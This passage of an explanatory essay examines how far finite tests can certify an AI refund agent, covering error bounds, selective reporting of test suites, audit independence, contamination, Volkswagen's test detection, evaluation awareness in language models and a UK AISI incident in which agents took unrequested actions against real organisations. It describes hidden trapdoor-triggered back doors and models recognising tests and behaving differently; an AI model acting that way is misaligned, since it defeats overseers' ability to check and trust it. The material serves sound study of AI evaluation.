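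Let ε be the highest share of tests in which the condition holds, and δ the lowest share of real uses in which it holds. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is the number of tests, drawn independently at random from the test mix. Whatever method the certifier uses to estimate the harm in real use, its average error for at least one of the two systems is at least:

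(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that none of the m tests meets the condition when each test has a probability of exactly ε of meeting it. Both systems then produce the same results, so the certifier must give the same estimate for both. Their true risks differ by at least δL, so the estimate's error, averaged over the two systems, is at least δL/2. Srivastava's proof uses a looser step that gives a quarter instead of a half, so the true limit is about twice as high as the one it proves.

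Suppose the unsafe refund agent pays whenever a customer pastes in a letter from a bank, and such payments are always against policy. Letters appear in 0.1% of test conversations, but in 10% of real ones once customers learn that they work. Each wrongful payment counts as a loss of 1, so L is 1. After 300 tests the bound is 0.1/4 × 0.999^300, or 1.9 percentage points, which is about 185,000 conversations a year. If letters had been as common in the tests as in use, about 30 of the tests would have included one and the bound would be practically zero.

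A certifier can also choose each test based on earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this doesn't always help by scattering the condition over the inputs with a hash function, which assigns each input an effectively random number. Any new input the certifier picks then has the same chance ε of meeting the condition. The lower bound on the average error becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same ε and L, the bound after 300 tests is less than 0.02 percentage points, or about 1,750 conversations a year. This is far below the earlier figure because a condition scattered at random is, on average, as rare in use as in tests.

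Srivastava uses cryptography to make the condition rare for an adaptive tester but common in use. A trapdoor function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The unsafe model misbehaves only when two parts of the input match under such a function. Someone with the key can produce matching inputs, while a tester without it has practically no chance of finding one. The construction requires that such functions exist, which nobody has proved, and that the tester can't compute the function forwards. It describes a deliberately planted back door better than an ordinary flaw.

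Access to the model's internals helps if the certifier can build a probe, which reads the model's internal activity and flags when the condition holds. Suppose the probe flags 90% of conversations where the condition holds and 5% of the others. If it flags 13.5% of real conversations, the condition holds in (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 10% of them. Srivastava shows that the sample size needed for this estimate depends on the probe's quality and the desired precision, not on how rare the condition was in the tests.

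But the calculation assumes a random sample of real conversations. A certifier who has one can run the agent on it directly and use the zero-failure bound. The certifier also has to know how often the probe misses the condition, which is hard to measure without examples of that condition. Srivastava's correction of the estimated harm for the probe's mistakes also contains an algebraic error, so the published sample sizes for estimating total risk aren't reliable.

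### Several environments, and rules without exceptions

A certifier may also want one set of tests to cover several known settings, such as customers in 100 countries. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that one set can cover them all if the settings overlap. If they have no inputs in common, the certifier must in general test each one separately, so 100 countries need about 100 times as many tests as one.

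The method, importance sampling, draws cases from a common pool and reweights each result for a given country. Suppose refund conversations come in ten kinds, each kind is much the same everywhere, and the pool contains equal numbers of each. In one country, lost parcels make up 30% of conversations and the other nine kinds share the rest equally. Squaring the ten shares, adding them up and multiplying by ten gives 1.44. If the pool matched the country's mix exactly, the figure would be 1.

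Wu and colleagues define the χ²-radius as the excess over 1 for the worst-fitting setting with the best possible pool. Their method needs a number of tests proportional to one plus this radius. If no country fits the pool worse than this one, covering 100 countries multiplies the number of tests needed by about 1.44, and by a further factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of countries.

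Low overlap therefore makes the method harder to use, but not impossible. Wu and colleagues need a separate overlap condition to prove that the dependence on the radius is unavoidable for this type of method. Like any reweighting, the method also requires the certifier to know how common each input is, which the shop can't know for a country it hasn't entered yet.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for rules without exceptions, even a very large number of tests can fail to give a reliable estimate of how many inputs cause failures. Suppose order numbers have 40 binary digits, so there are about 1.1 trillion of them, and the agent either never fails or fails on 2,001 consecutive order numbers. A small circuit can implement this fault with two comparisons. Even after 137 million tests, no method can guarantee a two-thirds chance of estimating the number of failing order numbers to within 1,000.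 This holds whether the certifier chooses tests at random or adapts them to earlier answers, because most runs of 2,001 consecutive numbers will contain no tested number.

This fault affects only about two in a billion order numbers. A guarantee on the failure rate would allow it, unless real orders happened to fall in the affected run.

### Are trained models as bad as the worst case?

The main objection to these results is that they concern worst cases. Developers don't train a refund agent to fail on a random-looking set of inputs, and trained models may behave more regularly than arbitrary functions. The researchers largely accept this. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier, and say their addition experiment doesn't establish how certificate size grows for trained models. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained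 models have hidden conditions. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, but prove it only for circuits.

Wu and colleagues also give an example of how regularity can make testing effective. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of chosen features are "yes". Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, even though the class of such functions may be enormous. If the certifier knows that the system computes some parity function, each random test has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one, and a wrong one has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests.

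Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, reach a similar conclusion for agents trained by rewards. They find that having many different agents that earn the same reward makes auditing hard only when the differences between them show up in only a few places. Suppose an auditor has to identify which of 1,000 equally likely candidates a company has deployed. If each query can expose at most one candidate, 300 queries give at most a 30% chance of success, whereas ten queries are enough if each rules out half of the remaining candidates.

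The objection is therefore serious, but it doesn't by itself justify certifying untested inputs. A certifier who relies on regularity has to specify what kind, as a software tester does with the uniformity hypothesis, and then find evidence for it. In the addition experiment, the only direct evidence here on trained models, errors clustered enough for a targeted search to help, but the search still missed some, including all of one model's errors.

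### Where the missing assumption can come from

*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) distinguishes obligations, which require a system to show some behaviour, from prohibitions, which forbid one. Tests can confirm that an agent is able to pay a refund, but not that it never pays one against policy. Even trying every input can't confirm this, since the agent might respond differently next time. Testers can conclude more if they assume that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Tests that stop after a fixed number of steps can also miss behaviour that starts later, as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves for simple programs.

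A mathematical proof about the system itself is one source of further assumptions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that using only queries to check a language model on every text up to a given length can take one query per text. A proof therefore needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all refund forms that follow a fixed template. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the networks that researchers can fully verify are still far smaller than those in general use, except where engineers deliberately keep them small, as in some aircraft control systems.

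Limiting what the model can do is often easier. *Conflux* (2026) describes an evaluator that assumes the language model might propose any action and, without running the model, searches through everything that a formal description of the surrounding safeguards would allow. For the shop, the certifier could describe the payment tool and the $200 hold, then check whether any sequence of requests leads to a payment that violates the policy. If the description is finite and a complete search finds no violation, the result covers every conversation, provided the real software matches the description.

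*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes another design, in which AI systems produce a verifiable certificate with every output. A refund agent could attach the order record and the policy clause to each payment request, and the payment tool could refuse any request that the record and clause don't support. Because the tool would check each payment, the shop would depend less on predicting the agent's behaviour in advance.

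Sometimes the assumption comes from how the model is used. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) studies evaluators who see only a model's outputs on test cases that the developer may have used in training. These evaluators can be accurate only if real use is concentrated on few enough inputs for the tests to cover most of it. Talwar cites a collection of Reddit posts in which 10,000 of 3.46 million distinct words make up nearly 93% of the words written. For a program that reads single words aloud, testing those 10,000 could cover most of its use. Whole refund conversations repeat much less often, so the same approach would leave more of the shop's traffic untested.

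Inspecting a network's internals can answer some questions that testing its behaviour can't. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks with identical inputs and outputs at a given delay but different internal wiring. No number of input-output trials at that delay could tell them apart, but recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also found that, in general, the number of experiments needed to certify a claim about a network's workings depends on how much information each experiment gives for distinguishing the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. At a 5% error rate, the minimum average number of experiments is 3.0 divided by that amount of information, or 300 if each experiment yields 0.01 units.

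He and colleagues applied this to seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims. These claims were narrow, for example that a certain number of attention heads carry the answer in a particular task. To certify the refund agent this way, someone would have to establish a much broader claim, that no other part of the model takes over in conversations nobody has tried.

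## Who chooses the cases, and what does a pass mean when they have a stake?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that whoever picked the test cases didn't care about the results. In practice, the supplier of the refund agent wants a pass, a bounty hunter wants a failure, and an outside assessor may want more work from the same client. People without such motives also pick unevenly, as the experiments on haphazard selection showed. But someone with a stake can use private knowledge of the system to choose cases, and can often decide which results others see.

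### Four kinds of chooser

The supplier knows the agent best. It has records of what went wrong in training and what earlier customers complained about, so it can write tests that no outsider would think of. But it will tend to include the problems it has already worked on and leave out those it hasn't fixed or noticed. A pass shows only that the agent can handle the cases the supplier chose. If the supplier reports a failure, the buyer has more reason to believe that result than a pass, because the supplier had an interest in hiding it.

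A paid outside assessor picks cases more freely, but usually within a scope agreed with the client. An assessor hired to test written conversations won't test photos. Brundage and colleagues point out that even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the assessor may believe that future work or continued access does. A supplier can also benefit from hiring several assessors, even if they are all honest. Suppose the agent fails in 5% of conversations and five assessors each test it on 59 random cases. Each assessor has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so there is a 22% chance that at least one will see none, and the supplier can publish only that report. A pass from a paid assessor therefore means more if the reader knows the agreed scope and how many assessors the supplier hired.

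A public body doesn't need the supplier's fees, and it can test for harms that no customer would pay to investigate, such as harm to people who never use the product. It will probably favour the harms named in its mandate and tests it can apply to every firm, so it may miss problems specific to one firm. It may also depend on the developer for access or even for cases. When the UK AI Security Institute found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI had provided the malicious requests. A pass from a public body is easier to compare across products, but it covers only what the body's mandate and access allowed it to test.

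An adversary who earns a reward for each failure looks for the cases most likely to fail. Suppose the shop offers $1,000 for any conversation that makes the agent pay against policy, and each attempt costs a tester $5 worth of time. An attempt is worth making if the tester thinks it has more than a 0.5% chance of success. If many skilled testers try and then give up, they presumably think their chances are lower than that. This is good evidence that the agent is hard to manipulate, but not that it handles honest customers well. If nobody claims the reward, it may also be because nobody tried, or because a fraudster found a trick and kept it secret. At $200 a refund, using the trick six times brings in more than the reward.

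### Running twenty suites and publishing one

A supplier who chooses which results to publish can mislead a buyer even if every case is random and every verdict is correct. If an agent fails in 5% of conversations, a suite of 59 random cases has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. If the supplier runs 20 such suites and may publish whichever it likes, the chance that all 20 contain a failure is about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of getting at least one clean suite to publish. A buyer who sees only that suite would not see any of the roughly 59 failures expected across all 1,180 cases.

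A buyer who knows how many suites the supplier ran can correct for this by finding the failure rate p at which the chance of getting at least one clean suite is only 5%:

1 − [1 − (1 − p)^59]^20 = 0.05, which gives p = 9.6%

| Suites run, one published | Chance of a clean suite if the agent fails 5% of the time | Bound from a clean suite of 59 cases | Clean cases needed in the suite to rule out 5% |
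|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 59 |
| 5 | 22% | 7.5% | 90 |
| 20 | 63% | 9.6% | 117 |
| 100 | 99% | 12.0% | 148 |

The correction requires fairly little extra testing, since doubling the length of the suite makes up for 20 attempts. But it works only if the buyer knows how many attempts there were.

A supplier gains much more by discarding individual cases than by discarding whole suites. If it runs 65 cases and may drop up to six, perhaps citing technical problems, it can present 59 passes and no failures 96% of the time. A buyer who knew this could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 17%. The auditors' rule that an untestable item counts as a deviation would prevent this.

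### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by user votes. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers tested many private versions of a model and released only the best one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

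The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much scores could differ by chance alone. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less helpful because the researchers report in one place that testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50.

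In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators object that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. They estimate the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They also say that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows, that they have published their policy since March 2024, and that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error.

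The overlap in the margins doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider who can keep the higher of two scores from equally good models benefits from this kind of noise. The margins were around 21 points, and if these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score just over 20 points too high on average. That is more than LMArena's estimate, which assumes more votes, and much less than 100. Willison made a similar objection to an earlier statement by the operators, saying that it didn't address vendors submitting dozens of models and publishing only the highest scorer.

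LMArena's best argument is that the effect of luck on a released model's score fades as new users vote, because their votes had no part in selecting the model. If a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in. But fresh votes don't remove real differences between versions, so a provider can still pick the one that best suits Arena's users. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps providers find their best models.

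A safety certificate usually isn't updated with new votes, so a lucky result stays on it. The certifier can still correct for luck in the same way, by letting the supplier choose whichever of its versions it likes and then testing that version on new random cases.

Both sides of this dispute have a stake. Several of the paper's researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers also report that large providers receive far more of Arena's data, which can help them train for the test. This is a separate problem from choosing among results.

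### When an evaluator who expects selection still loses

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with one of the same size made up of the best results from a larger set. It finds that an evaluator who knows about the selection can do better or worse with the selected sample, depending on how the results vary.

Suppose a long test gives the agent a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 20 scores will be about 7.5 points too high on average, but an evaluator who knows that it is the best of 20 can subtract the 7.5. The corrected score is more informative than a single random score because its standard deviation is only 2.1 points instead of 4. Normal errors are seldom far above the average, so the best of 20 almost always falls in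 a narrow range.

If the errors instead follow an exponential distribution, with occasional large errors upwards, selection raises the standard deviation from 4 points to 5.1 and the evaluator is worse off. An earlier draft, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), explains that the dividing line between helpful and harmful selection is the Gumbel distribution, for which selection just adds a constant that the evaluator can subtract. Even with normal errors, the evaluator would do better to see all 20 scores, because their average has a standard error of only 0.9 points.

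Selection is more damaging when a test produces a pass or a failure instead of a score, as safety tests usually do. Once the supplier can discard enough failures, it can show a perfect record for any agent, good or bad. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) uses a medical example to show how selection can hurt an evaluator who is fully aware of it. A researcher treats one patient in each of two cities. In each city, the treatment is equally likely to raise a patient's outcome by 1 or do nothing. Without treatment, each patient is equally likely to score 0 or 1.

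If the researcher reports the result from one city chosen in advance, a score of 2 occurs 25% of the time and implies an expected benefit of 0.75, averaged over both cities. If the researcher reports only the better of the two results, a 2 occurs 44% of the time and the expected benefit after a 2 falls to 0.71. Suppose the treatment is worth adopting only if the expected benefit exceeds 0.73. The evaluator should then accept it after a 2 from the city chosen in advance, but never after a 2 reported as the better of two results. Under selective reporting, the evaluator therefore misses a worthwhile treatment and the researcher never wins approval. Both would be better off under rules that credibly prevent it.

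By contrast, an evaluator who will accept unless the evidence is very bad can gain from selection, because a poor result is especially convincing if it was the better of two. A safety certifier should normally be demanding, so the loss from selection is more relevant to certification.

These findings mostly assume that the evaluator knows how many results the other side could choose from. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this number tends to harm the evaluator, although selected evidence can sometimes still be better than random evidence. Evaluators may also fail to correct properly for the selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* reports a laboratory test of the theory. Participants playing the researcher behaved as predicted, but those playing the evaluator deviated significantly from the predictions. The researchers always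 benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

### Which claim should the certifier check?

A certifier who can't test everything could let the supplier propose what to test. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check only one fact about a speaker who wants approval whatever the facts are. The listener announces the rule in advance, and the speaker then makes the most favourable claim the rule allows.

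Suppose the refund agent's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 on lost parcels, and likewise on disputes. The certifier wants to accept if the two add up to at least 1, but has time to measure only one. If the certifier always measures lost parcels and accepts at 0.5 or above, the decision is wrong 25% of the time. If the supplier may choose which one to show, and the certifier accepts at two thirds or above, the decision is wrong 17% of the time, and no other rule does better. The supplier's choice helps here because an agent that can't reach two thirds on either kind of conversation is probably not good enough. But the certifier has to raise the pass mark to allow for the choice.

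With three kinds of conversation, the best rule can require a random check. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be good or bad at each kind, and the certifier wants it to be good at two or more. If the supplier only has to show that the agent is good at one kind, every agent that is good at exactly one passes. These agents make up three of the eight equally likely combinations, so the certifier is wrong 37.5% of the time. If instead the supplier must claim that the agent is good at two specific kinds, and the certifier tests one of them at random, an agent that is good at only one has a 50% chance of being caught. The error rate falls to 19%. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this is the lowest possible rate, and that the best rule without a random check is wrong 25% of the time.

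No rule can remove all the errors if the certifier can check only one fact. Suppose an agent has to be good at handling both lost parcels and disputes. An agent that is good at only one can make the same claim as an agent that is good at both, and will pass if the certifier checks the one it is good at. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the chance of wrongly rejecting the agent that is good at both, plus the chances of wrongly accepting each of the two agents that are good at only one, is at least 1.

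In their model, a check reveals the truth exactly. A real certifier would need a random sample of conversations for each check, and each result would have its own margin of error.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already requires independent audits of one kind of AI system, automated tools that screen job applicants. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. Auditors must calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

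According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in an organisation that does. This makes the auditor more independent, but the employer still decides whether to hold an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers have "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them, and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the first six months.

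An employer that publishes no audit may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply to it. Applicants can't tell whether that is the reason, so they can't treat a missing audit as a warning sign, as they could if every employer had to publish. The employers that do publish may be those with the best results, so the nineteen audits can't show how hiring tools in the city perform overall.

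The choice of data can also hide a disparity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the audits must use historical data, which in some circumstances can come from other employers' use of the same tool. Suppose ten employers pool their data, and each has the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. The tool selects 50% of men at every employer, but it selects 47.5% of women at nine of them and 30% at the tenth. The pooled impact ratio is a reassuring 0.92, while the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.6.

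The rules also largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the problems that such laws need to address. They have their own stake, since their company developed software to help employers comply.

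Enforcement could have limited the employers' discretion, but it has been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised the city's handling of complaints and found some of its compliance reviews inaccurate.

### Who sets the scope and who can redact in late 2026

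Outside assessment of the leading AI developers still depends largely on agreements with those developers. OpenAI's four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

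This kind of access could help detect selective reporting, because someone who works inside a company is more likely to learn how many test suites it ran. But if the developer exercises its right to redact and removes a passage about 40 failed cases for confidentiality, readers may never learn that there were 40. The report could avoid this by stating how many cases and failures each redaction affects, without revealing their content.

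Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose the measures, decide how to draw out the behaviour and set the criteria for success, instead of checking only the methods that the company selected. Auditors could also widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. The proposal calls for common standards so that results are comparable and companies can't seek out lenient auditors. These aims can conflict, because the freedom to make a test stricter also lets an auditor make it easier, so Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors.

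One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can provide. The proposal also gives cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it could catch | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mainly using the system from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
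| AAL-2 | Months, with some access to internals, records and staff | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | The areas they sampled are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to the models | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
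| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. Checks for cherry-picking first appear at AAL-2, where auditors repeat some of the company's own tests. A buyer who reads an AAL-1 report therefore shouldn't assume that someone has checked whether the company ran other test suites and left them unpublished.

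The levels also address the choice of which model to audit. A developer has many models and versions at once, and an auditor may examine the best-behaved one while a riskier one runs elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and it is one reason they want to audit whole companies. Some of the proposal's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if developers adopted it. This is the same kind of stake that they ask auditors to disclose, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

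### What the remedies cost

Drawing cases at random works only if the supplier has already committed to a version of the agent and handed over the complete list of conversations. If the supplier knew the draw in advance, it could fix the agent for just those cases, and if it could still edit the list, it could remove conversations where the agent did badly. The certifier needs access to private logs for this, and someone has to pay for separate tests of rare attacks.

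With a sealed test set, the supplier doesn't see the cases before the test or keep them afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments in which neither side can observe more than it should, but say that developers and testers have tried one such system only on small models that weren't in production. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the certifier marks a legitimate refund as wrongful, the supplier can contest the verdict only by seeing the conversation, which the certifier then can't reuse. An outside body could review the sealed cases instead, but this would require another set of experts.

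A registered plan fixes the questions, measures and pass mark before anyone knows the results. It stops a supplier from running 65 cases and then excluding six by claiming they had technical problems. However, it doesn't help if the supplier can register 20 plans and mention only one, so the register has to be public and complete. A rigid plan can also prevent a tester from following up a surprise. The certifier can avoid this by registering a plan only for the random sample and leaving the search for faults open-ended.

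Publishing every run is the most direct answer to selective reporting. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena should permanently publish the scores of all submitted models, including private versions, and limit how many a provider can test at once, for example to three. In the example of 20 suites, publishing every run would replace a misleading clean result with a good estimate of the failure rate. The 59 failures in 1,180 cases give a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 6.2%.

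But a supplier that must publish an early prototype's failures might not submit it, or might test it privately where no rule applies. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a case in which the evaluator does better by allowing some selection, because the researcher would otherwise provide no evidence. Results from abandoned versions can also mislead readers about the final one. A register could limit these problems by recording every run immediately, with its version number, and releasing the details only when the supplier asks for a certificate.

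The last remedy is to have someone other than the audited firm pay. Brundage and colleagues require this from AAL-3 upwards and want progress on alternatives to the current model by the end of 2026. In the meantime, auditors could limit how much they earn from one client. Other fields often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees, but specialised auditors may find this hard to meet because there are so few leading AI developers.

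An AAL-2 audit of one developer might cost more than $1 million. A levy on all developers would spread that cost and let a public body assign the auditors, so developers couldn't shop around for them. Auditors would still have a reason to please the developer if they needed its permission to see its models, because they could lose that access after an unwelcome report.

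## What if the developer or the AI can tell which cases are tests?

A random sample represents the untested conversations only if the refund agent handles both in the same way. That stops being true once the supplier or the agent can recognise the tests. The supplier may tune the agent to tests it knows, the test conversations may end up in the training data, or the language model may detect that it is in a test. The certifier could then see 300 passes from an agent that treats real customers quite differently.

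In the worst case, a conversation recognised as a test provides no evidence about the others, so the certifier has to leave it out. The table applies the zero-failure bound to the conversations that remain. It assumes these are still a random sample and that the agent never mistakes a real customer for a test.

| Recognised conversations, out of 300 | Conversations left | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures among them, at 95% confidence |
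|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 150 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 270 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 288 | 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 0 | No limit |

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of a product that detected its test. American regulators certify a new model's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed, published schedule of speeds. In a notice of violation dated September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how the cars detected this test. Software in the engine's control unit tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure. On rollers, for instance, a car can run for many minutes without anyone turning the steering wheel.

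When the inputs matched test conditions, the software ran what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", and the car met the emission limits. At all other times it ran a "road calibration" that made the emission controls less effective. According to the EPA, nitrogen oxide emissions then rose to 10 to 40 times the compliant level. Volkswagen had sold nearly half a million of these cars in the United States.

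Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. Two were Volkswagens that passed on laboratory rollers, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

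Volkswagen blamed technical issues and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulator tested the recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had helped only slightly. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after it became clear that regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In its 2017 plea agreement, it also admitted that a software update from around 2014, which it had presented as an improvement, used the steering angle to recognise tests more precisely.

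A few drives on public roads exposed this, even though three cars are a tiny sample. Repeating the laboratory test could never have done so, because the cars detected that each run was a test, which puts them in the bottom row of the table.

### When test cases or their fixes enter training

A supplier can get a misleading pass without intending to deceive anyone. If the certifier uses the same 300 conversations every year, the supplier's engineers will try each new version on them and keep the changes that help. Copies of the conversations may also reach the internet and end up in the next language model's training text. This is called contamination, and the developer may not know it has happened.

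One way to measure the effect is to write new test items that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public collection of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned 1,205 new problems and matched them to the old ones on measures including the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

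Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop more. But many of the leading models hardly dropped, and all of them could solve problems they could not have seen. A drop of this size can still matter for a safety claim. If accuracy falls from 95% to 87%, failures rise from 5 to 13 in every 100 cases, which is 2.6 times as many.

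Making two test sets equally difficult is hard, though. In 2019 Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, which they attributed to slightly harder photos rather than to researchers having tuned their models to the old ones.

A certifier with access to the shop's logs can avoid that problem. It could draw 600 conversations, give the supplier a random half and keep the other half sealed, so that the halves differ in difficulty only by chance. Suppose the agent passes all 300 known conversations and fails nine of the sealed ones. If knowing the cases had made no difference, there would be about a 0.2% chance that all nine failures fell in the sealed half.

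Repairs create the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent fails six of 300 random conversations, or 2%. The supplier adds an instruction to deal with each of the six, the certifier reruns the same 300, and the agent passes them all. The new instructions may have removed the underlying fault, or each may work only for the conversation that prompted it, in which case the agent would still fail almost 2% of the time with the public. The certifier can't tell which from the rerun. If the certifier used 300 new random conversations instead, an agent that still fails 2% of the time would have only a 0.2% chance of passing them all.

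Rerunning the old conversations shows whether the repair has broken something that used to work, but the certifier can't use those passes to estimate a failure rate.

### Models that notice the test

Fresh conversations don't help if the language model can tell from their style that they are tests. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it is common in the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI agents are weakening,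 some faster than the institute expected.

A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it. The figure would also be more informative if compared with the rate in real use. If the model suspected a test in 95% of real conversations too, tests and real use would look much the same to it, and its test results might carry over well. They would be less likely to carry over if the two rates were far apart.

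Even the measured rate of awareness in tests depends on the evaluator's method. Most developers have another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point to two Claude models that UK AISI examined. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so in only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four fifths.

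Asking the model whether a task was a test may suggest the idea to it. As Donnelly and colleagues note, the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while working on the original task.

Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a simple probe for six open models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from a real user, the probe identified which was which more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores were barely related to whether an answer mentioned a test. A model's internal activity can therefore carry information about whether a prompt is a test even if the model seldom writes about it.

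### Replaying an attack on a real software project

In July 2026 an accident at UK AISI produced unusually direct evidence of what models do when it isn't clear whether they are in a test. The institute was testing hacking skills by asking models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond the task and took actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

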